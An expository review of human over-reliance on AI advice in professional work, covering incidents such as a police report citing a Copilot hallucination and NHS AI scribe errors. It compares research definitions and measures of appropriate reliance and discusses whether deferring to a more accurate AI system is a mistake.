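# Detecting and correcting over-reliance on AI systems in professional use

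## How people work with AI advice

Over-reliance on AI means acting on an AI system's output when one should not. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers, describes it more simply as accepting incorrect output, though researchers still dispute the exact definition. Under-reliance is the opposite error of rejecting or ignoring output that was correct and would have helped. Both errors matter in medicine, software development, law and office work, where many people now get answers, drafts and finished work from AI systems but remain responsible for what they do with them.

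In October 2025 West Midlands Police wanted to keep supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa, in Birmingham. On 24 October a senior commander gave the city's safety advisory group, which advises on large public events, a written risk report stating that the club's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, reported that one interviewee had traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination, the usual term for plausible but false output from a language model. The force had not properly checked all the material it relied on. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI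 error* reported that the chief constable told inspectors and MPs that nobody had used AI for the report, then admitted in a letter to MPs that somebody had.

Computing attributed the ban itself to the AI error, which overstates the error's role. The advisory group first decided on the ban on 16 October, eight days before it received the report, although its chair intended to use the report to consider the question afresh. Cooke also listed seven other inaccuracies, none of which he attributed to AI. Most overstated the disorder that Maccabi supporters had caused in Amsterdam a year earlier, and he concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's assessment. The people who read the false search result probably already expected something like it, although checking a fixture list would have shown that it was false.

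### Four forms of use

The police ran a search and accepted the answer. Professionals also receive AI output as advice on a particular case, alerts, drafts and requests for permission. What they must do to accept, check or reject it depends on the form.

In medicine, an AI recommendation may be a mark on a suspicious region of a mammogram or an answer to a doctor's question about which drug to give. The doctor accepts it by deciding the same way and rejects it by deciding otherwise. To check it, the doctor goes back to the evidence, either by reading the image unaided or by opening the guideline behind the answer. Accepting the recommendation is very often right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical studies, describes a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 participants in which AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard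 reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading work by 44%.

Some AI advice arrives as unrequested alerts. Hospital software may calculate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and interrupt a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. Accepting the alert means acting on it, such as by ordering blood tests, and checking it means looking at the patient and the chart. Rejecting it may take a single click, which the software can record as an override. Staff see only the alerts that fire, so they can't easily judge how good the system is. Sánchez reports that when researchers independently tested one deployed sepsis model, its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that it scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its risk estimates had also drifted from the true rates,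 and nobody had noticed in routine use.

When AI advice comes as a draft, the professional edits existing text. AI scribes, which transcribe a consultation and write the note for the patient's record, are a common clinical example. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* describes another, a language model that has helped staff at one London hospital trust write discharge letters since August 2025. A doctor accepts a draft by signing it, and unaltered text goes into the record. To check the draft, the doctor has to compare it with the source, which for a scribe is a conversation that has already ended. Rejection can range from changing a word to deleting the whole note. Omitting a single word can reverse a finding. In a case from The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a scribe left "null" out of the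 test result "null demyelination", which means no loss of the insulation around nerve fibres.

People sometimes notice a mistake in an AI draft and still fail to remove it. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy London man in his twenties who had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. An AI-generated summary in his record wrongly listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". According to an NHS representative, a member of staff noticed the error and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The patient found out when he was invited to a diabetic eye screening. The saved record alone doesn't show whether a staff member believed the summary or made a slip of this kind.

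An AI agent carries out a task in many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads a program, edits files and runs commands, and it can stop before certain steps to ask the developer for permission. The developer can check a step by reading the proposed command or the changed lines and working out what they would do. They accept by approving the step or telling the agent to stop asking, and reject by refusing the step or giving new instructions. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product teams, rates the risk of over-reliance as higher where an AI system can act without giving the user a chance to review the action.

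Many developers hold back from using AI where mistakes have serious consequences. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users worked with coding agents. They used AI mainly to write code in areas they knew (67%) and to debug (61%), while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) also reports that developers use manual checks to decide which code reaches production.

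### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and people can have one without the other. A doctor with forty notes to sign before going home may distrust the AI scribe that wrote them and sign anyway. A surgeon may trust a planning tool but never use it.

Surveys mostly measure people's attitudes to AI advice. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), about 48% of developers said they trusted AI output at work when they could easily verify it, 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Another 12% did not trust it for most work tasks. Developers may not actually verify the output they could easily check, and finding out whether they do requires observing them.

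Over-reliance on AI leads to two kinds of error, a distinction that *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) takes from older work on automation. People commit errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. Both appear in the experiments that Sánchez reviews. The accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect, and also when the AI missed a cancer. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because there is no record of bad advice for an investigator to trace.

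The distinction between errors of omission and errors of commission is less clear when an AI system writes a draft. A doctor who signs the note from which the scribe dropped "null" affirms a false finding, which is an error of commission. If a scribe leaves out a symptom that the patient mentioned in passing and the doctor signs the note, the doctor has made an error of omission, and nothing on the screen would have prompted a correction.

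### From cockpits to language models

These ideas come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, especially its work on aviation and industrial control rooms. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse meant relying on a machine too much, and disuse meant neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. Abuse meant designers and managers automating a task without regard for the people who must then work with the machine.

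Disuse, which means neglecting a good machine, counts as an error alongside misuse. One trial in Sánchez's review may be an example of disuse. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 92% by itself on a test of diagnostic reasoning, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%. Some of the physicians with access may have ignored good advice, but they may also have worded their questions poorly.

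In 2004 Lee and See gave the field its account of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. On this view, raising users' trust is not in itself an improvement. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey brought together research on complacency, the decline in checking that follows a run of reliable performance, and automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. They explained both largely by where people direct their attention, and found both in experts as well as beginners. According to Vaishya and Vaish, the US Federal Aviation Administration tells operators that pilots must keep up their manual flying and continually check automated output for plausibility.

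An autopilot has a narrow job, so pilots can learn over years where it fails. Learning where a language model fails is harder, because it will produce text on nearly anything, and the text reads well whether or not it has any basis. According to BJGP Life's *The double-edged sword*, an AI scribe will almost always deliver a summary of the consultation, even if it picked up only a few lines or none at all. Gaps and clumsy wording in a human colleague's notes are often a sign that the writer was unsure, and readers of AI-generated notes lose that sign. Vaishya and Vaish argue that a fluent, coherent recommendation also makes people less likely to work out an alternative for themselves. There is also more to check. A warning light conveys one claim, whereas a discharge letter may contain thirty, and any of them can be wrong while the rest are right.

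Because the tools are general, people can also ask them questions whose answers they are poorly equipped to judge. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports on a study, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Asking for help where one knows least is sensible, but it means the person reading the answer often lacks the knowledge to spot a mistake.

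Citations can help correct over-reliance, but only if people open them. Of the developers who answered Stack Overflow's question about citations, 93% called them at least somewhat important. Microsoft warns that users may trust output more simply because it includes sources, and that even incorrect explanations can raise trust. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary, the editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* study said that a reference does not guarantee that the system has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

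### How many professionals use AI

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a random sample of US employees, reports that in August 2026, 16% used AI daily in their jobs, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use reached 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and did not exceed 17% in any other industry. In an earlier round of the same polling, workers who used AI used it most often for writing, research and problem-solving, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

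Doctors are well ahead of that average. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned US physicians in January and February, found that 72% used at least one AI tool, up from 48% in 2024. Its headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, which rose from 13% to 39% in two years. About 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a survey by the company Doximity in which more than half of physicians said by November that they used AI every day.

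The OpenEvidence figures come from the service's own records, so they do not depend on what clinicians remember or admit. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and in that period about 952,000 verified clinicians sent about 271 million questions. A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the service most relative to their numbers. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

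Estimates of AI scribe use vary with the date and the question asked. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports that 14% of 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs) surveyed in August 2025 were using one, and another 39% intended to start soon. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* reports that 40% of British GPs say they have used one, a broader measure than current use. In Australia, more than 40% of doctors use them, according to a Digital Rights Watch report that Cullen (2026) cites in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* In Stack Overflow's survey, 73% of developers who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. Participation is voluntary, so the survey may over-represent enthusiasts.

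### Why real use is hard to study

In a laboratory experiment the researcher picks the cases, knows the right answers and decides which advice will be wrong. In a clinic or a law office the right answer is often unknown. The *JAMA* researchers had 271 million questions to work with and still could not tell whether the answers were correct or whether they changed anyone's care. Sometimes the truth arrives late. The Swedish mammography researchers had to wait for the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds before they could rule out that AI support had let more of them through. (It had not: there were 1.55 per 1,000 participants with AI and 1.76 without.)

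The patient watchdog Healthwatch England says in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) that it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes. Asking users can't resolve this, because they can report only the errors they noticed. In the 2025 survey of British GPs, 32% of those with a scribe reported that it made errors often or always, but a GP who never checked the notes would have reported none. Healthwatch England also collected 44 accounts from patients, several of whom had found mistakes that the professional had missed. Patients volunteered these accounts, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they do show that some errors get past the person responsible for the note.

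Microsoft's guide notes that rare mistakes may be harder for users to detect. They also take researchers more work to find. Suppose a system is wrong in one case out of 100 and its user accepts half of the wrong answers. Over-reliance then occurs in one case out of 200, so a reviewer who wants 50 examples has to go through about 10,000 cases and establish the right answer in each. The overall rate of agreement is of little help, because a user who accepts every answer agrees with this system 100% of the time, and one who rejects only the wrong answers agrees with it 99% of the time.

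Finally, most experiments are too short for habits to form. A volunteer who spends an hour on invented cases, knowing she is being watched, has no time to become bored with a tool that is usually right. Clinicians have had that time, since 90% of OpenEvidence's users return from one month to the next. A longer study could track how their checking changes, but developers may update the system during the study. If a doctor checks fewer answers in June than in January, she may have grown careless, or the answers may have improved enough to need less checking.

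## What counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance on AI can mean accepting wrong output, accepting wrong output when one would have been right alone, making less than the best possible use of the advice, or relying on AI in a way one would not endorse on reflection. Whether a doctor who checks fewer AI answers in June than in January is over-relying on them depends on the definition.

Three hypothetical cases show where these definitions differ. A junior doctor asks an AI service for the dose of a drug she has never prescribed, gets a wrong figure and knows too little to doubt it. A developer reads every line a coding agent changed and runs all the tests, but the code later fails on an input no test covered. A solicitor forwards forty AI contract summaries to a client without opening the contracts, and all forty happen to be accurate.

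### Accepting wrong output

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simple definition as Passi and Vorvoreanu. A reviewer can apply it knowing only what the system recommended, what the user decided and what the right answer was. It suits a hospital that wants to count the wrong doses that get past its staff, since the patient suffers the same harm however the error came about.

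It is less convincing as a judgement on users. By this standard, the junior doctor and the developer over-relied, but the solicitor, who checked nothing, did not. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this approach outcome-graded, because nobody can say whether the reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. In their example, an AI makes the same prediction for two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Accepting the advice was then appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no lender could have told the applications apart.

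Fok and Weld prefer to judge the user's strategy: people rely appropriately if they accept advice when they can expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. They may base that expectation on the tool's past record, the kind of case or the direction of the advice. Experienced photographers, for example, often override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where it tends to go wrong. Someone who knows that a tool rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and look harder at the cases it clears. Under this approach, the junior doctor did nothing wrong if the service is usually better at choosing doses than she is. The solicitor can no longer defend himself by saying that the summaries turned out fine. He would need some reason to expect them to be better than his own.

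Telling right advice from wrong does not guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, and they decide for themselves when it is wrong. With the AI, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Both use the AI almost perfectly, but Blake is still wrong nearly half the time, and treating the advice differently would not help.

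Liu and colleagues instead complain that final results cannot show whether a user weighed the advice before accepting it or complied blindly, so they study how people read, copy and edit the output.

### Accepting wrong output when one would have been right alone

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, count people as over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve more effectively on their own. Their definition is meant to capture the difference the AI makes to the user's performance, which a count of accepted errors does not. Hunter and colleagues leave each organisation to decide when the AI is less effective than a person. Effectiveness can include speed, and they accept that a quick, reasonably accurate answer is sometimes better than a slow, more accurate one. For example, a doctor who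 could write a better email to a patient in twenty minutes isn't necessarily over-relying on AI if she sends an adequate AI draft after one minute.

The junior doctor no longer counts as over-reliant, because she would have got the dose wrong on her own. The developer counts if he would have written the code correctly himself, even though he checked the tool's code carefully. The solicitor again does not count, because the summaries were right. One could also read the definition as applying to a type of problem rather than a single case. The solicitor would then be over-reliant if he is generally better than the tool at summarising contracts.

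The difficulty lies in the word "alone". Without the AI service, the junior doctor would probably have rung the pharmacist, who would have known the dose. If the right comparison is with what she would otherwise have done, she over-relied after all. This comparison and the comparison with working alone may give different results in a hospital, but they give the same result in an online experiment, where the participant has no one else to ask.

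Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) built a measure on this definition in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Participants decide once without help, see the AI's advice and then decide again. The measure leaves out cases where the first answer already matched the advice, because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Schemmer and colleagues calculate two ratios from the remaining cases.

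Relative AI reliance = cases with the user first wrong, the AI right and the user finally right ÷ all cases with the user first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = cases with the user first right, the AI wrong and the user finally right ÷ all cases with the user first right and the AI wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. Low relative AI reliance means the user often rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake, which is under-reliance. Low relative self-reliance means the user often gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which is over-reliance.

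Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched from a wrong answer to right advice about 30% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept a right answer against wrong advice about 72% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as to right advice, which suggests that they were reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers instead took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

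If someone switches at random, with the same probability every time, their two ratios will add up to 1 on average. In the group without explanations, they added up to 1.01. Another group also saw which words had most influenced the AI, and their ratios were 39% and 69%, which add up to 1.08. This is weak evidence that the second group could tell good advice from bad, and the rise in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

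A single overall rate of appropriate reliance can hide how often people reject wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

### A worked example

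Suppose a person and an AI system separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 74, only the AI on 16, only the person on 6, and neither on 4. The AI therefore gets 90 right and the person gets 80.

Suppose two users, A and B, both start with this record, see the AI's answers and decide again. User A switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 16 cases in which only the AI was right, and keeps the right answer in 2 of the 6 in which only the user was right. User B switches in all 16 and keeps the right answer in all 6. In the remaining 4 cases, both users accept the AI's answer, which repeats their own mistake.

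| | Final answers that match the AI | Correct final answers | Wrong AI answers accepted or matched (of 10) | Right answers given up for wrong ones (of 6) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 94 | 88 | 8 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| User B | 94 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always accepting | 100 | 90 | 10 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ignoring the AI | 78 | 80 | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

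Both users had an agreement rate of 94%, but user B got eight more answers right. User A did better than an unaided person but would have done better still by accepting every AI answer. In disputed cases, user A switched to the AI's answer 75% of the time when it was right and 67% of the time when it was wrong. These choices were not much better than random. Someone who picked 16 of the 22 disputed cases at random and accepted the AI's answer in those would average about 87 correct answers overall, and user A got 88.

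The table also shows a flaw in the simplest definition. Even a person who never looks at the AI's answers gives 4 of its 10 wrong ones, because they both make the same mistakes. A reviewer who sees only final decisions would count those 4 as over-reliance.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance over a series of cases, as accepting a larger share of the recommendations than the share that is correct. Both users over-rely by that definition, since they accept 94% of the answers from a system that is right 90% of the time. User B's excess consists entirely of the 4 shared mistakes. A perfect user would have rejected those too, because rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always produces the right one.

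Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate the range of final accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate. If the system is right 90% of the time and the user accepts 94% of its answers, final accuracy can be anywhere from 84% to 96%. User B is at the top of that range and user A is in its lower half. If the system is right 70% of the time and the user accepts 70% of its answers, the range is 40% to 100%. A user who rejects more than a fifth of the answers from a system that is 90% accurate will be less accurate than one who accepts them all, however well they choose which to reject.

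### Falling short of the best achievable use

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a contradiction in earlier experiments. People with AI advice often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed the advice too little. But most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they followed it too much.

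To resolve this, Guo and colleagues separate how often people accept advice from how well they choose when to accept it. They start with the cases in which the user's own answer differs from the AI's. The reliance level is the probability that the user goes with the AI in those cases:

Reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ user's own answer)

They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right given everything visible, and picks the better one. The appropriate reliance level is how often this decision-maker goes with the AI. A user who goes with the AI more often than that over-relies, and one who does so less often under-relies.

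The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score, the best result anyone could expect from combining the two answers. The baseline is the score of the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it. Guo and colleagues divide the user's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to accept advice as often as the user does. Discrimination loss is the rest, and comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases. They express both losses as multiples of the gap between the benchmark and the baseline.

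In the worked example, suppose first that a visible feature, such as the type of question, marks the 16 disputed cases in which the AI is right. The benchmark is then 96, the baseline is 90 and the gap is 6. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 16 of the 22 disputed cases, and so does user A. User A therefore has no reliance loss and does not over-rely, despite accepting eight wrong answers. User A's whole shortfall of 8 from the benchmark is discrimination loss, equal to 1.33 times the gap. A person who accepts every AI answer does over-rely, with a reliance loss of 6, or 1 times the gap, but still gets two more answers right than user A.

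Now suppose that users cannot tell which of the disputed cases the AI gets right. It is right in 16 of the 22, so the ideal decision-maker accepts its answer every time and scores 90. User A, making the same decisions as before, now under-relies on the AI. So does user B, who could only have reached 96 correct answers by luck. Whether deferring to a more accurate system is a mistake depends largely on whether users can recognise its errors.

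Researchers therefore have to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could have known, which is difficult when every case is a different text. Guo and colleagues suggest an upper and a lower bound. They calculate the upper bound by treating the observed data as the whole truth, which credits the ideal decision-maker with too much knowledge. They calculate the lower bound by grouping similar cases, which discards some of the available information.

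The framework can change how we explain the results of published experiments. Bansal and colleagues asked people to answer law-school admission questions with AI advice, and suspected that explanations didn't help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did accept the advice more often than was ideal, but lost very little by it. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. Helping participants recognise when the AI was likely to be wrong might therefore have done much more good than telling them to trust it less.

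In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little by considering their judgments too. Participants who were told the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of influential words. The two groups had similar reliance loss, but the first had less discrimination loss.

The framework gives more sensible results for the three invented users than a count of errors does. The junior doctor's own guesses would mostly be wrong, so her appropriate reliance level is close to 100% and she does not over-rely. If the patient's record contained a clue that the dose was wrong, such as a very low body weight, the ideal decision-maker would have used it. Her error then counts as discrimination loss, even though she didn't know enough to recognise the clue. The developer's one failure has little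 effect on measures that average over many cases. If he could see no sign that the change was faulty, the ideal decision-maker would have accepted it too.

The solicitor over-relies if he would do better than the AI on any recognisable kind of contract. His luck doesn't change this, because the framework uses expected results. But a researcher with only those forty summaries would find no over-reliance, since accepting them all was the best possible policy in that sample. Guo and colleagues also assume that users form their own answer before deciding, which he never did.

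Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, object that Guo's measure covers the acceptance of correct advice but not the rejection of wrong advice. The objection holds for the reliance level alone, which is the same for users A and B, but not for the whole framework, because discrimination loss captures the difference between them.

### Relying in a way one would not endorse on reflection

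The other three definitions need a right answer, or at least an agreed way of scoring decisions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. The same is true of much professional work, such as deciding how firmly to word a letter to the other side in a dispute, or how to tell a family that treatment has stopped working. A lawyer or doctor can still rely too much on AI for these decisions. One way to define over-reliance here is as reliance they would not endorse if they thought about it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses a similar test.

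The test can also detect harms that do not show up in the decisions. A trainee radiologist who accepts only correct AI readings for a year scores perfectly on every formula above, but may finish the year unable to read a scan. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that studies rarely measure loss of skill or loss of agency, and recommended measuring both.

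For the three users, the test depends more on their reasons than on their results. The developer would probably stand by what he did. The junior doctor might stand by asking the AI but regret acting on its answer without checking a second source, since the drug was new to her. The solicitor would probably be embarrassed. If he had first tested the tool on several hundred contracts and decided that reading each one wasted the client's money, he might defend the same behaviour.

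People's reflections are not a very reliable guide, however. Someone who has just learned that the advice was wrong can easily say they should have checked it. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people before telling them whether the advice was right. It is harder to settle whose endorsement should count. A doctor with forty notes to sign may sincerely believe, after thinking it over, that signing them unread is the best use of her time, but her patients may disagree. In professional work, the user's endorsement is too weak a standard by itself, because other people bear much of the harm from a mistake.

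### Inconsistent use in research

Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments from 729 search results and found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. Ten experiments followed what they call the traditional view, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a "dominance" approach, which classifies decisions by whether the technology's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful.

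The same behaviour can have opposite names under these views. If the user is wrong at first and switches to the AI's correct answer, this is appropriate reliance under the traditional view, correct AI reliance under Schemmer's approach, and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. If the user and the AI are both wrong and the user's answer stays wrong, this is over-reliance under the traditional view, but the case is excluded under Schemmer's approach.

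Even the review by Raees and Papangelis defines over-reliance in two ways. The main text defines it as accepting incorrect advice. The appendix formula divides the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones by the number of cases in which the user and the AI first disagreed. User A accepted 8 of the AI's 10 wrong answers, a rate of 80%, but the appendix formula gives 4 out of 22, or 18%. User B's rate is 40% by the main text's definition and zero by the appendix formula. Readers who compare over-reliance rates from two papers therefore need to check which numerator and denominator each paper used.

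For numerical judgements, researchers have an older measure of how far advice moves people:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If a surveyor first values a house at £400,000, the AI suggests £500,000 and the surveyor settles on £475,000, the weight of advice is 0.75. This does not measure whether £475,000 was a better valuation. The formula also ignores direction, so a surveyor who reacted against the advice and went down to £325,000 would score 0.75 too. Campagner and colleagues note that the measure is informative only for numerical decisions. On a yes-or-no question, a user either switches or doesn't, and the formula divides by zero when the first answer already matches the advice. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would turn the surveyor's 0.75 into 1.33.

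The studies also provide little evidence about professionals. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were novices at the task, most of them recruited from online platforms. Twenty experiments had participants make an initial decision before seeing the advice, as Schemmer's ratios require. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no such step, and that adding one may make people stick to their first answer. For example, a doctor using an AI scribe receives a draft before she has written her own note, so there is no record of what she would have written without it.

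Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have focused on over-reliance and somewhat neglected under-reliance. Campagner and colleagues found plenty of under-reliance when they analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners in four diagnostic studies. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but this was a poor measure of whether the AI had improved the decisions. In the MRI study, the odds that a practitioner kept a wrong answer despite correct advice were almost seven times the odds that the practitioner switched to the correct one.

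Most of these measures come from tasks in which the user accepts or rejects one answer. Raees and Papangelis warn that they may not suit generative AI, whose output often has no fixed right answer. Drafts can also be partly right. A doctor who finds two of the three errors in an AI-written discharge letter and then signs it has rejected two errors and accepted the third, and scoring the whole letter as accepted or rejected would miss one or the other.

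## Whether it is a mistake to defer to a more accurate system

In the 100-question example, user A got 88 answers right but would have got 90 by accepting everything the AI said. Professionals who work with a more accurate system may be in the same position, and there is a strong argument for deferring to it:

1. On cases of this kind, the system is right more often than the user.
2. The user can't cheaply tell which of its answers are wrong.
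3. The aim is to get as many decisions right as possible.
4. So the user should accept the system's answers.

The conclusion does follow. Cases that both get right, or both get wrong, add equally to the two scores, so the system's lead must come from the rest:

System's accuracy − user's accuracy = share only the system gets right − share only the user gets right

In the example, the system gets 90 cases right and the user gets 80. The difference arises because only the system is right in 16 cases and only the user is right in 6. A user who can't tell these two groups of cases apart will, on average, lose more than they gain by overriding the system. Anyone who thinks deference is a mistake therefore has to reject one of the premises.

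The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon be consistently better than people alone in parts of medicine. Where that is so, they wrote, keeping humans in the loop to correct the AI "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI.

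### Accuracy on the case at hand

A system can be more accurate than its user on average but less accurate on a kind of case the user can recognise. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. When the AI was unsure, giving an intermediate probability, radiologists reading alone did better than the AI. About one in five radiologists was also more accurate than the AI overall, so the argument for deferring to a more accurate system did not apply to them.

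A system's accuracy may also have been measured under easier conditions than those of daily work. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial in which GPT-4 alone outperformed physicians who had access to it. Clinicians had written the case summaries, so neither GPT-4 nor the physicians had to question a patient or decide which details to record. Goh and colleagues warned against reading the result as support for AI diagnosis without physician oversight.

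Scoring can also favour the AI. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians working unaided followed clinical guidelines only 50.5% of the time, largely because of omissions rather than unsafe proposals. The scoring penalised omissions more heavily than extra tests or referrals, so a model could score well by listing everything. A patient who has to undergo the extra tests might rate the physician's and the model's plans differently.

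Defenders of deference can reply that the user should defer on a narrower class of cases. If the system is weak on uncertain X-rays, a radiologist can read those and defer on the rest. They can add that people are poor judges of when to make an exception. Medical Economics, citing the *JAMA* essay, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. This is a good reply where somebody has measured accuracy for each kind of case, but a hospital that has only one overall figure doesn't know which cases its radiologists should read themselves.

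### What a second judgement adds

A less accurate person can still improve on a system if the two make different mistakes. The AI in the X-ray experiment saw only the image, while radiologists usually also have the patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. An opaque patch on a lung may be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the AI had an area under the curve of 0.85, and that ideally combining its predictions with the radiologists' would raise this to 0.88.

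How much a person can add depends on how much their information overlaps with the AI's. In the theoretical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people and AI do best together when they know mostly different things, even if the people combine the two sets of information imperfectly. But as the AI improves, the errors people make in combining them eventually outweigh the benefit of their knowledge, and the AI does better alone. Chess seems to have followed this pattern. According to Medical Economics, programs playing alone had surpassed even the best teams of human and program by 2017.

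A second judgement also has to be independent, and an AI system, like a person, can be swayed by seeing someone else's answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case separately before comparing its answer with theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence in a study of eight models, and it can make the AI's answer better or worse. If a doctor enters her own diagnosis first, the AI's agreement is therefore weaker evidence that she is right.

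Defenders of deference reply that a doctor who has information the AI lacks can often give it to the AI. This works for a laboratory result or a note about a cough, but less well for the look of a patient who is getting worse, which she may notice without being able to describe.

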